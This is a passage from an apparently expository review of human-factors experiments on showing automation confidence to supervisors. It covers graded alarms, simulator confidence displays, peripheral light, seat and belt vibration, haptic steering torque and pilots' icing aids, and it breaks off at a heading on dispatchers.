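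A designer who ignores how many drivers will switch an alarm off can choose the wrong threshold. Suppose one setting catches 95% of failures but 40% of drivers switch the alarm off, while a less sensitive setting catches 88% and only 10% switch it off. (The shares of drivers are invented.) Across all cars, the first setting would alert drivers to 57% of failures and the second to 79%.

### Alarms with more than one level

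The main proposed remedy is the likelihood alarm, which has two or more levels to show how probable a problem is. An amber light might mean "possibly" and a red one "probably". A likelihood alarm differs from one that becomes more urgent as a hazard gets closer. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, report that likelihood alarms can reduce some of the problems of binary ones. An early test in 1988 was promising but had only four participants.

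In a larger experiment, 60 people ran a simulated chemical plant much like the one described above. For every 100 containers, a plain alarm gave 68 alerts, all red. A graded alarm also gave 68 alerts, but 52 were amber and only 16 were red, and 14 of those 16 were true.

When people could not check the containers themselves, those with the plain alarm answered about two-thirds of alerts. Those with the graded alarm answered 99% of red alerts and 31% of amber ones. The graded-alarm group also made fewer wrong decisions and completed more orders.

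People with the graded alarm may not have caught more faults. In a later experiment with very similar settings, 29% of amber alerts were true. If the same share were true here, about 15 of the 52 amber alerts would have been true, and people with either alarm would have repaired about 19 faulty containers. Those with the graded alarm would have made about 13 unnecessary repairs, compared with 26 for the other group. Grading restored the response to red alerts, but people ignored most of the amber ones, including about ten that were true.

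People without a picture of the container ignored most amber alerts, but those who could look at one before deciding checked 92% of them. With the picture available, people using the graded alarm checked only 37% of red alerts and acted directly on the rest, while people using the plain alarm checked 92% of its alerts. The two groups made equally few mistakes, but those with the graded alarm completed more orders because they spent less time checking.

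The later experiment compared four alarms, again with 60 people, and gave them no way to check. About 30% of the containers were faulty.

| Alarm | Share of alerts that were true | What people mostly did |
|---|---|---|
| One level, low threshold | 43% | Answered some |
| Two levels | Red 88%, yellow 29% | Answered nearly all red and some yellow |
| Three levels | Red 88%, amber 50%, yellow 18% | Answered nearly all red, split over amber, ignored yellow |
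| One level, high threshold | 69% | Answered all |

The plain alarm with the high threshold produced the best results. I calculate from the settings that it gave no alert for about 8 of every 30 faulty containers, compared with about 1 for the low-threshold alarm. Yet the people who used it missed the fewest faults of any group, because they answered every alert. The three-level alarm came second in overall accuracy and was significantly better than the low-threshold alarm, whereas the two-level alarm was not. Of the 14 people with three levels, 10 treated yellow alerts as if there had been no alert.

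Raising the alarm threshold instead of adding levels is reasonable if people would otherwise ignore the weaker alerts. In these experiments, though, missing a fault was no worse than making an unnecessary repair. An alarm that misses a quarter of failures would be harder to justify if each failure could cause a crash.

Some evidence suggests that people also respond better to a warning that states a probability. In an economic game, players were more likely to take protective action when the warning gave the odds than when it only told them to act. A message that combined the odds with a recommendation kept most of the benefits of both.

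Failures are much rarer on the road than faulty containers were in the laboratory, so the lower level of a driving alert would be far less accurate. Suppose the upper and lower levels used the thresholds from the lane-keeping example that catch 69 and 95 of 100 failures. Over about 1,670 hours of driving, the upper level would give 138 alerts, half of them real. The lower level would add 1,955 alerts, just over one an hour, of which only 26 (1.3%) would be real.

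Even if the lower level only prompted a glance at the road, those 26 failures would effectively be missed once drivers learned to ignore it. The laboratory results are somewhat encouraging because people readily checked doubtful alerts when checking was easy. But about 29% of those alerts were real, and no participant had to keep checking for months while finding almost nothing.

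## Visual confidence displays in driving simulators

A confidence display shows a machine's confidence on a continuous scale or in several levels, for example as a bar that shrinks in fog. Drivers do not have to respond each time it changes, so a low reading that is not followed by a failure may do less harm than a false alarm. But they have to look at the display, which takes their eyes off the road or whatever else they are doing. Most of the evidence on whether the display is worth this distraction comes from driving simulators, where researchers can make the automation fail without endangering anyone.

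### An uncertain face and seven bars

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a simple signal, a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, describes it as a cartoon face with a questioning look that appeared on the dashboard three seconds before an unclear situation. Only some of these situations required the driver to act. One group of drivers saw the symbol and another did not. Every driver used both a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation while doing other tasks.

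When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer minimum time to collision, by an average of 1.1 seconds according to Hopkins. This measure is the shortest time, at any point during an event, that the car would have taken to hit the obstacle if it had kept its course and speed. Drivers with the symbol also better understood the situation and the automation's fallibility, yet they trusted the automation more.

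The face is more like an alert than a scale, because it is either shown or not. In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested a scale with 59 drivers in simulated snow. The scale was a column of seven boxes that emptied as visibility fell. A red marker beside the second box showed the level below which the car could no longer guarantee its performance.

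Drivers with the boxes took over faster when they had to, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They may have used the boxes to judge when looking away was safe. This is sensible if the display is accurate, but dangerous if it stays full when the system is about to fail.

These drivers also trusted the automation less than drivers without the boxes, whereas the face had raised trust. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) notes the contrast and describes the face as anthropomorphic and the boxes as abstract. Hopkins suggests it could also matter that Beller's automation controlled only speed and distance, while Helldin's also steered.

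Neither result by itself shows whether trust became better or worse calibrated. Lower trust may be justified in snow, as Helldin and colleagues argued, and higher trust may be justified if the automation usually performs well. To test calibration, researchers need to measure trust at several levels of automation competence and check whether it rises and falls with competence.

### The heartbeat display

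Kunze and colleagues displayed confidence as a stylised heartbeat on the instrument panel, with the rate shown as a number. The rate ran from 50 beats per minute when drivers could see more than about 1,000 metres to 140 when they could see less than about 90. The fog had four levels, and the panel flashed red for half a second whenever the rate rose.

The 34 participants first practised for 30 to 40 minutes, including several emergency manoeuvres. Then the car drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes at Level 3 while they searched for a target among similar shapes on a tablet. Only one of the two groups had the heartbeat display. The automation failed once, in the thickest fog, with a stopped vehicle ahead and another car passing on the right. Both groups got the same seven-second takeover request.

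| Average after the takeover request | With heartbeat | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. The gain in minimum time to collision is about the same as the one Hopkins reports for Beller's face, but its 95% confidence interval, based on the published figures, runs from roughly 0.1 to 2.1 seconds, so the true benefit could be tiny or very large.

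Drivers with the heartbeat did not react significantly faster, so they probably gained their margin by knowing more about the traffic when they reacted. Other measurements support this. When the researchers froze the simulation midway through the drive, in a similar traffic situation, the heartbeat group answered more questions about it correctly. Eye tracking also showed that when the fog closed in shortly before the failure, the share of time this group spent looking at the tablet fell by about 22 percentage points, and the share spent looking at the road rose by about the same amount. The other group's attention did not change significantly.

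Trust changed in the same way. During the drive, participants rated as a percentage how far they trusted the car to drive safely. These ratings rose and fell with visibility only in the heartbeat group, even though both groups could see the fog. Perhaps people without the display assumed that fog did not impair the car's sensors. This is good evidence that a display can make trust follow a system's competence from moment to moment.

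The display also had drawbacks. The heartbeat group reported putting in significantly more effort, and some participants particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the heartbeat. They also completed fewer search tasks than the other group, even when the heartbeat was at its slowest. Doing less on a tablet is desirable in thick fog, but in clear weather it removes much of the benefit of Level 3 automation. The display did not make participants more frustrated, and their own heart rates did not follow the one on the panel.

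It is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from having several levels. The heartbeat stayed at its maximum for the last 40 seconds before the takeover request, so the group that saw it had nearly 50 seconds' notice of trouble, while the other group had seven. A plain message to watch the road, shown when the heartbeat reached its maximum, might have worked as well. However, trust and work on the tablet both changed step by step across the fog levels instead of switching between high and low, which favours the scale.

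### One overall value or one for each function

The heartbeat and the seven boxes each reduce the whole car to one value. A single value is quick to read, but a driver who sees it fall does not know which function is in trouble. Suppose lane keeping has a 90% chance of getting through the next stretch of road and cruise control has a 99% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both succeed is about 89%. That figure would not show the driver that steering is the likely problem, so it would not help them decide whether to hold the wheel or cover the brake.

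A display with a separate value for each function could help drivers trust each one to a different degree. He, Kanaan and Donmez, in *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, tested such a display at the University of Toronto. Lines that appeared to lie across the road ahead showed how hard the car in front could brake before cruise control would fail to stop in time. Four lines meant cruise control could handle even a sudden stop, and fewer lines meant it could handle only gentler braking. Two more lines, parallel to the lane markings, turned red if lane keeping could no longer detect the markings.

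Unlike a probability, the cruise control lines show which situations the system could handle and leave the driver to judge how likely those situations are. A driver who notices a slow tractor beyond the car in front can combine that observation with what the lines show and brake early.

Few drivers seem to have done so. Each of the 48 participants, half of them novices, went through four situations that required them to intervene and four that did not. One group had only indicators showing which functions were on. A second group, which had the capability lines and a takeover request, paid less attention to the clues in traffic ahead and was less likely to act or get ready before a hazard developed. A third group also had a small map of the surrounding traffic and anticipated hazards more often than the first group did.

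In the situations that required intervention, the third group kept the largest minimum time gap to the car in front, but the second group also kept a larger gap than the first. The first group had neither the capability lines nor a takeover request, so the request alone could have produced the second group's larger gap. The experiment also tested only half of the design, since lane keeping never failed.

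Drivers also look longer at more detailed displays. In an on-road study by Kraft and colleagues, described by Hopkins, drivers preferred a display of six indicators, including whether the car had recognised the vehicle ahead and the lane markings, to one that showed only basic system status. However, they spent significantly more time looking at the detailed display instead of the road. An earlier display by Seppelt and Lee, which showed the limits of cruise control as a changing shape, was also hard to understand at a glance. Drivers who had it still braked sooner and more consistently than those without it, and none of them crashed.

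None of these experiments compared a single value with separate values computed from the same estimates, so the case for separate values is mostly theoretical. It is strongest when the driver can respond differently to each one.

### Symbols, scales and position

A symbol such as Beller's face needs little explanation, but it can't show many levels of uncertainty well. Kunze and colleagues chose a heartbeat partly because people struggle to distinguish small differences between facial expressions. They also hoped that a humanlike display would raise trust when uncertainty was low, but it did not.

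A scale can show gradual change, but the driver has to work out what each level requires. Helldin's red marker partly solves this by showing where the guarantee ends. The heartbeat had no such marker, so drivers had to decide whether 110 beats per minute was a reason to put down the tablet. A few colours may be enough. Hopkins reports that Stockert and colleagues put a green, yellow or red bar beneath the speed reading on the windscreen, and that when cruise control failed, drivers braked on average about four seconds sooner with the bar than without it.

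The windscreen seems a natural place for a display because drivers can see it without looking down and designers can attach information to the object it concerns. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments* describes earlier work in which coloured overlays showed how the car had classified parts of the scene. The overlays improved drivers' awareness of the situation without changing their trust or mental workload. The researchers had worried that an abstract symbol hides the source of the uncertainty.

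Putting a display where drivers are already looking does not guarantee that they will act on it. In the largest of these experiments, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, had 215 people watch short documentaries on a simulated windscreen display while the car drove itself through a city and its suburbs for about 14 minutes. The researchers compared four groups:

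| Group | Average time looking at the video |
|---|---|
| Video only | 473 s |
| Video with uncertainty bars on either side | 512 s |
| Video that cut out when uncertainty was high | 376 s |
| Bars and interruptions together | 355 s |

The bars at the edge of the video grew and changed from green through yellow to red. Drivers who had them watched the video slightly longer than drivers who had neither bars nor interruptions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interrupting the video with a message to check the environment did reduce viewing. Both groups with interruptions watched less even during periods when the video was playing for everyone, so the reduction was not only due to having less to watch. Many of these drivers kept switching between the video and the road for a while after an interruption.

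The bars appeared more useful when combined with interruptions. When a pedestrian looked about to step into the road, drivers with both turned their attention to the hazard sooner than drivers with interruptions alone. One explanation is that the bars had become practically useful to them, because a growing bar meant the picture was about to disappear.

Kunze's drivers, by contrast, changed where they looked in response to a display that did not interrupt their task. But they were doing a dull search task instead of watching a documentary, and their panel flashed red when uncertainty rose. Drivers may respond to a visual display only when it interrupts them a little or when their other task is not very interesting. Neither experiment tested this directly, and Gerber and colleagues reported where people looked but not how well they took over.

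### A reliability display against a takeover request

Level 3 cars must have a takeover request anyway, so a confidence display is worth adding only if it improves on the request. Hopkins, also at the University of Toronto, compared the two in a simulator with 36 drivers aged 25 to 30 who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping.

Nineteen drivers saw a picture of hands on a steering wheel six seconds before a failure and heard a two-second beep. The other 17 saw Helldin's seven boxes, moved from the dashboard to the windscreen. The boxes began emptying well before a failure, reached the fifth level 26 seconds before it, and dropped below the threshold six seconds before it, when the same beep sounded. Every driver also drove without a display.

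Half of the drives had predictable failures, in which the car followed the edge line into a turning lane at a junction instead of going straight. Drivers had learned about this weakness in training and could see the junction coming. In the other drives, the car left its lane on a straight road with nothing to suggest that it would. The table gives the share of drivers who took over before the failure began.

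| Group and type of failure | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover request, predictable | 5% | 37% |
| Takeover request, unpredictable | 0% | 41% |
| Reliability display, predictable | 18% | 94% |
| Reliability display, unpredictable | 0% | 82% |

Drivers took over earlier with the takeover request, and earlier still with the reliability display, by a further 1.8 seconds at predictable failures and 2.2 seconds at unpredictable ones. At predictable failures, they also steered more smoothly with the reliability display than with the takeover request. At unpredictable failures, the two displays improved steering quality by similar amounts.

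Hopkins acknowledges that the comparison was unfair. Every fall in the boxes was followed by a failure, so drivers with the reliability display had more time to prepare. In a real car, the boxes would often fall and then recover, so a driver who took over at every fall would often do so needlessly and might eventually stop responding. The simulated boxes were also as accurate 26 seconds ahead as six seconds ahead, which a real forecast is unlikely to be.

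Despite the extra notice, drivers put their hands on the wheel at about the same time with either display, mostly just after the beep. They seem to have waited for the sound before getting ready, although the boxes had been emptying for at least 20 seconds. The groups also did not differ significantly in how much they used the tablet in the last 30 seconds.

More encouragingly, both displays helped most when drivers had no visible clues to the problem. The reliability display brought drivers' hands to the wheel 3.7 seconds earlier at predictable failures and 6.3 seconds earlier at unpredictable ones. The takeover request showed a similar pattern, with gains of 2.4 and 5.0 seconds.

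The boxes also raised trust in this experiment, whereas they had lowered it in Helldin's snow experiment. This may be because a warning came before every failure in the drives with a display, so drivers could rely on the car and display together even though the car itself had not improved. Unlike the heartbeat display, the boxes did not increase reported workload, and they reduced it at unpredictable failures.

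Another way to give drivers more time is to add a preparatory alert before the takeover request. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025) tested this in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, an online simulation study with 60 participants. (Lars Kunze is not the Alexander Kunze who led the heartbeat study.) Participants experienced takeover alerts in different traffic conditions and during different activities, some with a preparatory alert that communicated the car's uncertainty.

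Participants rated notice time, preparedness and the alerts' effectiveness higher when the preparatory alert came first, and they better understood the reason for the request. Their trust, tiredness and stress also had less influence on the results. Switching away from a demanding activity was still difficult, and only modestly easier with the preparatory alert. These results are mainly people's opinions of an online simulation, so they show that drivers might welcome such an alert but don't measure how many collisions it would prevent. A related idea, the monitoring request, asks drivers to watch the road without necessarily taking over.

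### From the simulator to the road

In several of these experiments, the displayed confidence depended on something drivers could see, such as fog or snow, so they could look up, confirm that the display was right and soon learn to believe it. On a real road, confidence might fall on a clear afternoon because of dirt on a sensor or an unfamiliar road layout. A driver who sees nothing wrong may then conclude that the display is faulty. In fog, a driver who has already been told that fog affects the sensors may not need a display. Kunze and colleagues did not test whether such an explanation would have made the other group's trust vary with the weather too.

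The unpredictable failures in Hopkins's study partly address the first worry, since drivers acted on a display when the road looked normal. But those drivers had already experienced both kinds of failure in training, and the display was never wrong. Drivers who had seen the displayed confidence fall ten times on clear roads without consequence might have reacted quite differently.

The displays were accurate because the researchers controlled both the reading and the failure. Hopkins's boxes, for example, were in effect a countdown. Gerber and colleagues had 18 experts watch the route and rate it continuously with a mouse wheel. Some rated how complicated the traffic was, and others how hard the scene would be for a machine to perceive or for a human to make decisions in. The average of these ratings is a reasonable stand-in for uncertainty, but not a car's estimate of its own competence.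 These experiments did not show what drivers do when such an estimate is wrong.

Each person also experienced only a few failures, though these were frequent for the time spent driving. The main result of the heartbeat study is based on one failure for each of 34 people, so a few unusually good or bad takeovers could have changed it a lot. Kunze and colleagues used a single failure because frequent ones would be unrealistic, but they accept that one in 20 minutes is still far more than a real system should produce. Failures were even more frequent in Hopkins's study, with two in every six-minute drive.

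People who have just practised emergencies and expect another one are likely to watch more carefully than a commuter whose car has not failed for a year. If drivers without a display were unusually alert, the experiments may understate how much a display would help an inattentive commuter. They may also overstate it, because the commuter might have stopped looking at the display months ago. Simulators also carry no physical danger, so Gerber and colleagues had to give people road signs to spot as a reason to look up from the video.

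The heartbeat group had a takeover request as well as the display, and Hopkins's drivers heard a beep with every takeover request, so neither experiment tested a silent failure while confidence was high, when a confidence display could do the most harm. If drivers look away more when the display is full, as Helldin's drivers may have done, and take over much better when it is low, a test with only announced failures at low confidence would show the benefit but not the harm. A fairer test would include some failures at high confidence and some low readings with no failure afterward, and compare takeovers across all of them.

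The sessions were also short, which leaves open how drivers would respond to these displays with longer use. Kunze's drive lasted 20 minutes and Gerber's about 14, while the two Toronto experiments used four drives of about six minutes each. A new display is still interesting after so little time, and drivers have little chance to tire of it or discover when it is wrong. All of Kunze's participants also went through the fog in the same order, with the worst conditions at or near the end, so the effects of fog are partly mixed with those of time.

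More time could help drivers who need to learn what the levels mean, but it could equally lead them to stop checking, especially if the system performs well. Kunze and colleagues doubted that people would keep up the effort the heartbeat required. They cited earlier research in which drivers began to miss changes after watching a visual uncertainty display for a long time. They recommended less obtrusive displays that people could notice without looking directly at them.

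## Touch, sound and peripheral light

Drivers can miss a change on a dashboard display if it happens between glances. They may also miss a change that happens during a blink or an eye movement (change blindness), or overlook something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. Checking the display more often reduces these risks, but it takes the driver's eyes off the road.

In the doctoral thesis that includes the heartbeat experiment, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, Kunze (2019) therefore looked for senses that drivers would not already be using. In a survey of 2,932 American drivers that Kunze cites, 45% said they would talk on the phone while the car drove itself, and 34% said they would text. Phone calls occupy hearing and texting occupies central vision, so touch and peripheral vision are more likely to be free.

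### What light, vibration and sound can convey

A light at the edge of the driver's view can show a level of confidence through its colour, size or pulse rate. Kunze, Marshall and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Variables for the Communication of Uncertainties Using Peripheral Awareness Displays*, tested how well people can tell such levels apart. The 25 participants sat in a driving simulator and looked at a tablet below a 50-centimetre strip of LEDs on the console. The researchers varied six features of the light, each across four levels.

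Participants first saw the levels in order and then in random order. Each time, they rated from 0 to 10 how well the light matched each of the four levels. The first column of figures shows, for the level people found hardest, how far the average rating for the correct level exceeded the next highest average.

| What changed | Smallest lead of the right level (points out of 10) | How logical (1–7) | How annoying (1–7) |
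|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 3.15 | 3.52 | 2.84 |
| Colour, blue to red | 0.60 | 5.32 | 2.24 |
| Pulse rate | 0.60 | 5.24 | 4.60 |
| Size | 0.32 | 5.04 | 3.00 |
| Brightness | 0.04 | 4.32 | 2.92 |
| Speed of movement | Wrong on two of four levels | 5.04 | 3.52 |

Position was by far the easiest to read, but participants found it the least logical way to show uncertainty, perhaps because uncertainty has no direction. Colour seems the best compromise, although people were not very sure of the middle levels. In an earlier study by Faltaous and colleagues, which Kunze describes, a light strip changed gradually from green to red. Most participants struggled to distinguish the shades and asked for fewer levels, such as red, yellow and green. Three or four levels may be the practical limit, and bright sunlight could lower that limit.

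Pulsing was the most annoying, so it suits the most urgent level. Designers have to limit flashes to three per second to avoid triggering seizures. A red-to-green scale would exclude many colour-blind drivers.

Vibration reaches drivers wherever they are looking, and its place on the body can show direction. It also grabs attention immediately, so a constantly vibrating seat could not stay in the background. Krüger, Driessen and colleagues (2020), in *Feeling Uncertain*, cite an experiment with a vibrating seat in which people understood signals for rising uncertainty more easily than those for falling uncertainty. They rated changes in strength and rhythm highest.

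However, people may be poor judges of vibration strength. *An Enactive Approach to Perceptual Augmentation in Mobility* (Krüger, 2022) reports a simulator study in which one version of a warning device always vibrated with the same strength, but most participants said that it grew stronger as the danger increased. A driver could similarly think that the machine had signalled a drop in its confidence when it had not.

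Sound also reaches drivers wherever they are looking. Its pitch or pace can show urgency, and the choice of loudspeaker can show direction. But music and conversation can mask small differences between sounds, and passengers hear every signal too. Participants in the study by Faltaous and colleagues found light the least annoying and wanted sound and vibration kept for urgent messages.

### A light strip and vibrating seat against the dashboard

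Kunze combined light and vibration in one display and compared it with the dashboard heartbeat. The light strip stayed dark when uncertainty was very low, lit up at the next level and became more conspicuous as uncertainty rose. At the highest of the four levels, the light was animated and the seat vibrated.

Twenty-four drivers each completed two 20-minute simulated drives at Level 3, one with each display. They did a visual search task on a tablet while fog thickened and cleared. The automation failed once per drive, with a stopped vehicle ahead, and drivers always got a takeover request seven seconds before they would have hit it.

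| Average | Light strip and seat | Dashboard heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the road, highest uncertainty | 45% | 32% |
| Share of time looking at the display, highest uncertainty | 1% | 8% |
| Time to look at the road after uncertainty rose from its lowest level | 2.6 s | 7.8 s |
| Minimum time to collision | 3.50 s | 2.50 s |
| Time to first takeover action | 1.25 s | 1.99 s |

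All of these differences except the last are statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in minimum time to collision, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.2 to 1.8 seconds. Drivers steered about equally sharply with both displays.

Drivers also rated mental demand and effort about 40% lower with the light and seat, and 20 of the 24 preferred them. One said they would "definitely notice" the light growing but might miss a changing number, so they had to check the dashboard more often. Trust fell by a similar amount with both displays, 17 to 19 percentage points for each step up in uncertainty. Freeing drivers' eyes did not help them get more done on the tablet, though. Even when uncertainty was lowest, they completed about 30 search tasks a minute with either display.

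This is good evidence for the combination, but it doesn't show which part worked. The light strip was simpler than the heartbeat and in a different position, and it was also paired with vibration. Kunze accepts that the dashboard display would probably have been rated higher with equally simple signs. The seat vibration was also in effect an early alert, and it came at the level where the researchers found the clearest differences in gaze.

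The strip's position probably helped too. It sat just above the tablet, so drivers doing the search task had it near the centre of their view. A driver looking at a phone in their lap might not see it and would have to rely on the seat.

### Blurred signals on a vibrating belt

The light strip showed one overall level. Krüger, Driessen and colleagues instead built uncertainty into a warning about other vehicles. Their 14 participants drove a simulated car themselves rather than supervising automation, but they had to decide how far to rely on a machine's sensors.

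Each driver wore a belt with 16 small motors, six of which stood for directions such as front left. The researchers spaced the rear motors more widely because people find it harder to locate a touch on the back. When the car was less than nine seconds from a collision, the matching motor began to vibrate, and it grew stronger as the time ran out. The strength was

$$\text{strength} = \max\left(\frac{9 - t}{9},\ 0\right)$$

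where *t* is the time to collision in seconds, 0 is the weakest vibration that people could feel and 1 is the strongest the belt could produce.

If the sensors detected a vehicle but could not tell which lane it was in, the vibration swept back and forth across both lanes' positions once a second. This meant only that something was somewhere in that range. *Feeling Uncertain* (Driessen, 2019), the master's thesis that first reported the experiment, compares the precise signal to pointing at something and saying that it is "exactly over here".

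In the main test, fog limited the drivers' view to 33 metres, about one second of travel at the target speed of 120 kilometres per hour. They drove with three versions of the belt:

| Signal for vehicles more than 33 metres away | Average minimum time to collision |
|---|---|
| Precise direction | 3.92 s |
| Blurred direction | 2.59 s |
| None | 1.24 s |

The third version of the belt gave no signal until the sensors could determine the lane with certainty. This was clearly the most dangerous version here, although Driessen describes it as the more conservative design. Drivers also reported a higher workload with it than with the blurred signal. They rated the blurred signal about as useful as the precise one, even though they drove less safely with the blurred one.

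Much of the benefit probably came from the earlier warning. A driver doing 120 km/h closes on a vehicle doing 80 km/h at about 11 metres per second. The blurred signal could begin when the vehicle was 100 metres, or about nine seconds, away. The silent version gave no signal until the vehicle was 33 metres, or three seconds, away, when the driver could see it anyway. To show that the blurring itself helped, the researchers would also have needed to test a version that gave an early but possibly wrong direction.

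The result is still a useful argument against hiding every uncertain estimate. If a system stays silent below a confidence threshold, the driver can't tell whether the road is clear or its estimate is too uncertain to signal. Krüger and colleagues raise a similar concern about systems that go quiet when they estimate that the driver has already seen the hazard.

The experimenter told the drivers beforehand that the car would be less certain about distant vehicles, which gave them some help in understanding the signal. They also met one hazard after another. In rain, when they could see well, the blurred signal made no significant difference to where they looked or how hard they found the drive. Krüger's thesis describes a similar result from an earlier study of less critical traffic, in which drivers felt that the belt supported them but did not drive measurably more safely.

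### Sight, sound and vibration compared

*Communication of Uncertainty Information in Cooperative, Automated Driving* (2023) compared the senses more directly. In the experiment, 34 people in a virtual-reality simulator received confidence information by sight, sound or vibration, or received none. Sound and vibration improved their experience, their trust in the automation and their sense of safety. Confidence information also led people to spend less time on their other task in critical situations.

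The last result agrees with Kunze's, in which drivers completed fewer search tasks as uncertainty rose, with either display. Both experiments also support using signals that drivers can notice without looking at them. However, Kunze's display relied on light for all but the highest level of uncertainty, whereas the virtual-reality experiment found its main benefits with sound and vibration. These findings could both be right if the benefit depends on whether people have to look directly at the signal.

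The trust results also differ. Sound and vibration raised trust in the virtual-reality experiment, but Kunze found no significant difference in trust between the two displays. A pleasant sound could raise trust in a poor system as easily as in a good one, so Kunze's takeover results are stronger evidence than increased trust that a signal improves safety.

### A steering wheel that pushes less when unsure

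The steering wheel can also carry a confidence signal. In haptic shared control, the driver and a motor turn the same wheel at the same time, and each responds to the other's force, so the driver can feel which way the motor is steering. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* compares this to riding a horse, which takes direction through the reins but can still avoid danger by itself.

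Labrujere (2020), in *The Effect of Complementing Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback*, gives a simple control law. One part of the motor's torque, or turning force, corrects the car's errors, and the other supplies the steering that the planned path needs. To turn this into a confidence signal, a designer can multiply the total by the machine's confidence, *c*, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$T = c\,\left[K_1\,(k_\psi\,\Delta\psi + k_y\,\Delta y) + K_2\,\theta\right]$$

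Here Δψ is the error in the car's heading, Δy is its distance from the planned path, and θ is the steering angle the path requires. The other constants set how strongly the motor responds to each. Labrujere's own version has no *c*, so its strength does not depend on confidence.

Unlike a light or a sound, weakening the torque makes the machine easier to overrule when it is most likely to be wrong, but the change is hard to read. Suppose that at full confidence, on a straight road with the car pointing the right way, the motor applies 4 newton metres for each metre the car is from the path.

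| Confidence | Distance from the path | Torque |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 m | 2 N m |
| 50% | 0.5 m | 1 N m |
| 100% | 0.25 m | 1 N m |
| Any | 0 m | 0 N m |

The driver feels the same push from a machine with low confidence and a large error as from one with high confidence and a small error. If the car is exactly on its path, there is no push at any level of confidence. A driver could nudge the wheel to feel how firmly it resists, but would need a reason to try. In a bend, the driver might notice the wheel turning less firmly than usual, but by then the car could already be running wide.

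A fading push also gets less noticeable as the situation gets more urgent, whereas Kunze's display got more noticeable. Drivers with a light grip may not feel the change, and those with their hands off the wheel won't. Drivers who do feel it may suspect a steering fault, or conclude that the motor is pushing less because their steering already matches the system's.

Torque also gives drivers little information about the future. In *Complementing Haptic Shared Control With Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance*, Vreugdenhil, Barendswaard and colleagues describe torque as a way to communicate what the automation is doing now, and propose adding a visual display. According to Labrujere, the display they used, which showed the car's future path and physical limits, reduced conflicts between driver and motor when the obstacles were stationary.

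Labrujere then tested visual displays for overtaking with 24 people in a simulator. The car travelled at 100 kilometres per hour and approached vehicles doing 80. The wheel began each overtake either 12.5 or 4.7 seconds before the car would have hit the vehicle ahead, at a distance of about 70 or 26 metres. Participants drove with torque alone, with the planned path projected onto the road, and with both the path and the limits of safe manoeuvring.

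Most participants preferred to see both the path and the limits, but the displays made no significant difference to how much drivers resisted the wheel or departed from the planned path. Labrujere suggests that people used the displays in different ways and had their own preferences about when to overtake. The experiment varied the information about the machine's intentions but kept the strength of its torque fixed, so it did not test whether drivers would recognise weaker torque as lower confidence.

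### What combining channels adds and costs

Combined channels can each convey different information. In Kunze's display, the light continuously showed the current level and the seat vibration marked the most important change. A driver who missed the light, or could not distinguish its colours, could still feel the vibration. Adding a light might also make steering torque more useful as a signal, since drivers would be less likely to mistake the weakening of the wheel for a fault if a light came on at the same time.

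Designers can also combine signals with interruptions, as Gerber and colleagues did by pausing a video when uncertainty was high. According to a summary published in January 2026, the interruptions did not significantly affect how much people remembered, and people rated all the designs equally usable.

Each added channel also gives drivers another signal to learn and may clash with signals they already know. Cars use vibrating seats and steering wheels for other warnings, such as lane departure, and regulations specify which senses some warnings must use. A driver who feels the seat shake has to work out whether the car is drifting, another vehicle is close or the automation's confidence has dropped.

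False alarms are a bigger problem when they come through touch or sound than through light. In the earlier lane-keeping example, the lower alarm level added about one alert an hour, nearly always false. Few drivers would mind a light strip changing from blue to purple that often, but many would probably switch off a seat that shook every hour for no apparent reason.

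## Self-assessment reports to pilots, robot operators and users of software agents

Many supervisors have more time than a driver. A dispatcher can read a report before a truck leaves, and a programmer can inspect code an agent has written before using it. These supervisors mostly decide whether to delegate a task or accept advice, so they need to know when the machine is likely to be right.

### Pilots with an icing aid

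Ice on an aircraft's wings or tailplane can cause a stall. Pilots lower the nose to recover from a wing stall but pull it up to recover from a tailplane stall, so bad advice about which surface has iced up can make a stall worse.

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested a neural-network decision aid that helped pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence, including its recent trend.

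Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. This matters most when the aid is wrong, because pilots who followed its advice can still recover if they abandon it in time.

Wrong advice given without confidence information can be worse than no advice. In another simulator experiment on icing, 27 pilots flew 20 approaches each, with one of two aids or no aid. Both aids helped when they were accurate, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those without an aid. The harm was particularly large when the aid gave instructions instead of describing the icing.

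Updated confidence can be more useful than an overall figure. Suppose, for example, that an aid is right 75% of the time and a pilot alone is right 70% of the time. A pilot who knows only these averages should always follow the aid. Now suppose the aid is right 95% of the time in the half of cases where its confidence is high and 55% of the time in the other half. If the pilot's own accuracy is 70% in both halves, the pilot can be right 82.5% of the time by following the aid only when its confidence is high.

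This gain depends on the aid's confidence being informative and on the pilot having time to use it. In early feedback on software for choosing a diversion airport, pilots wanted a guarantee beforehand that it was trustworthy, rather than having to work out how far to trust it during an emergency.

### Dispatchers who approve or cancel deliveries

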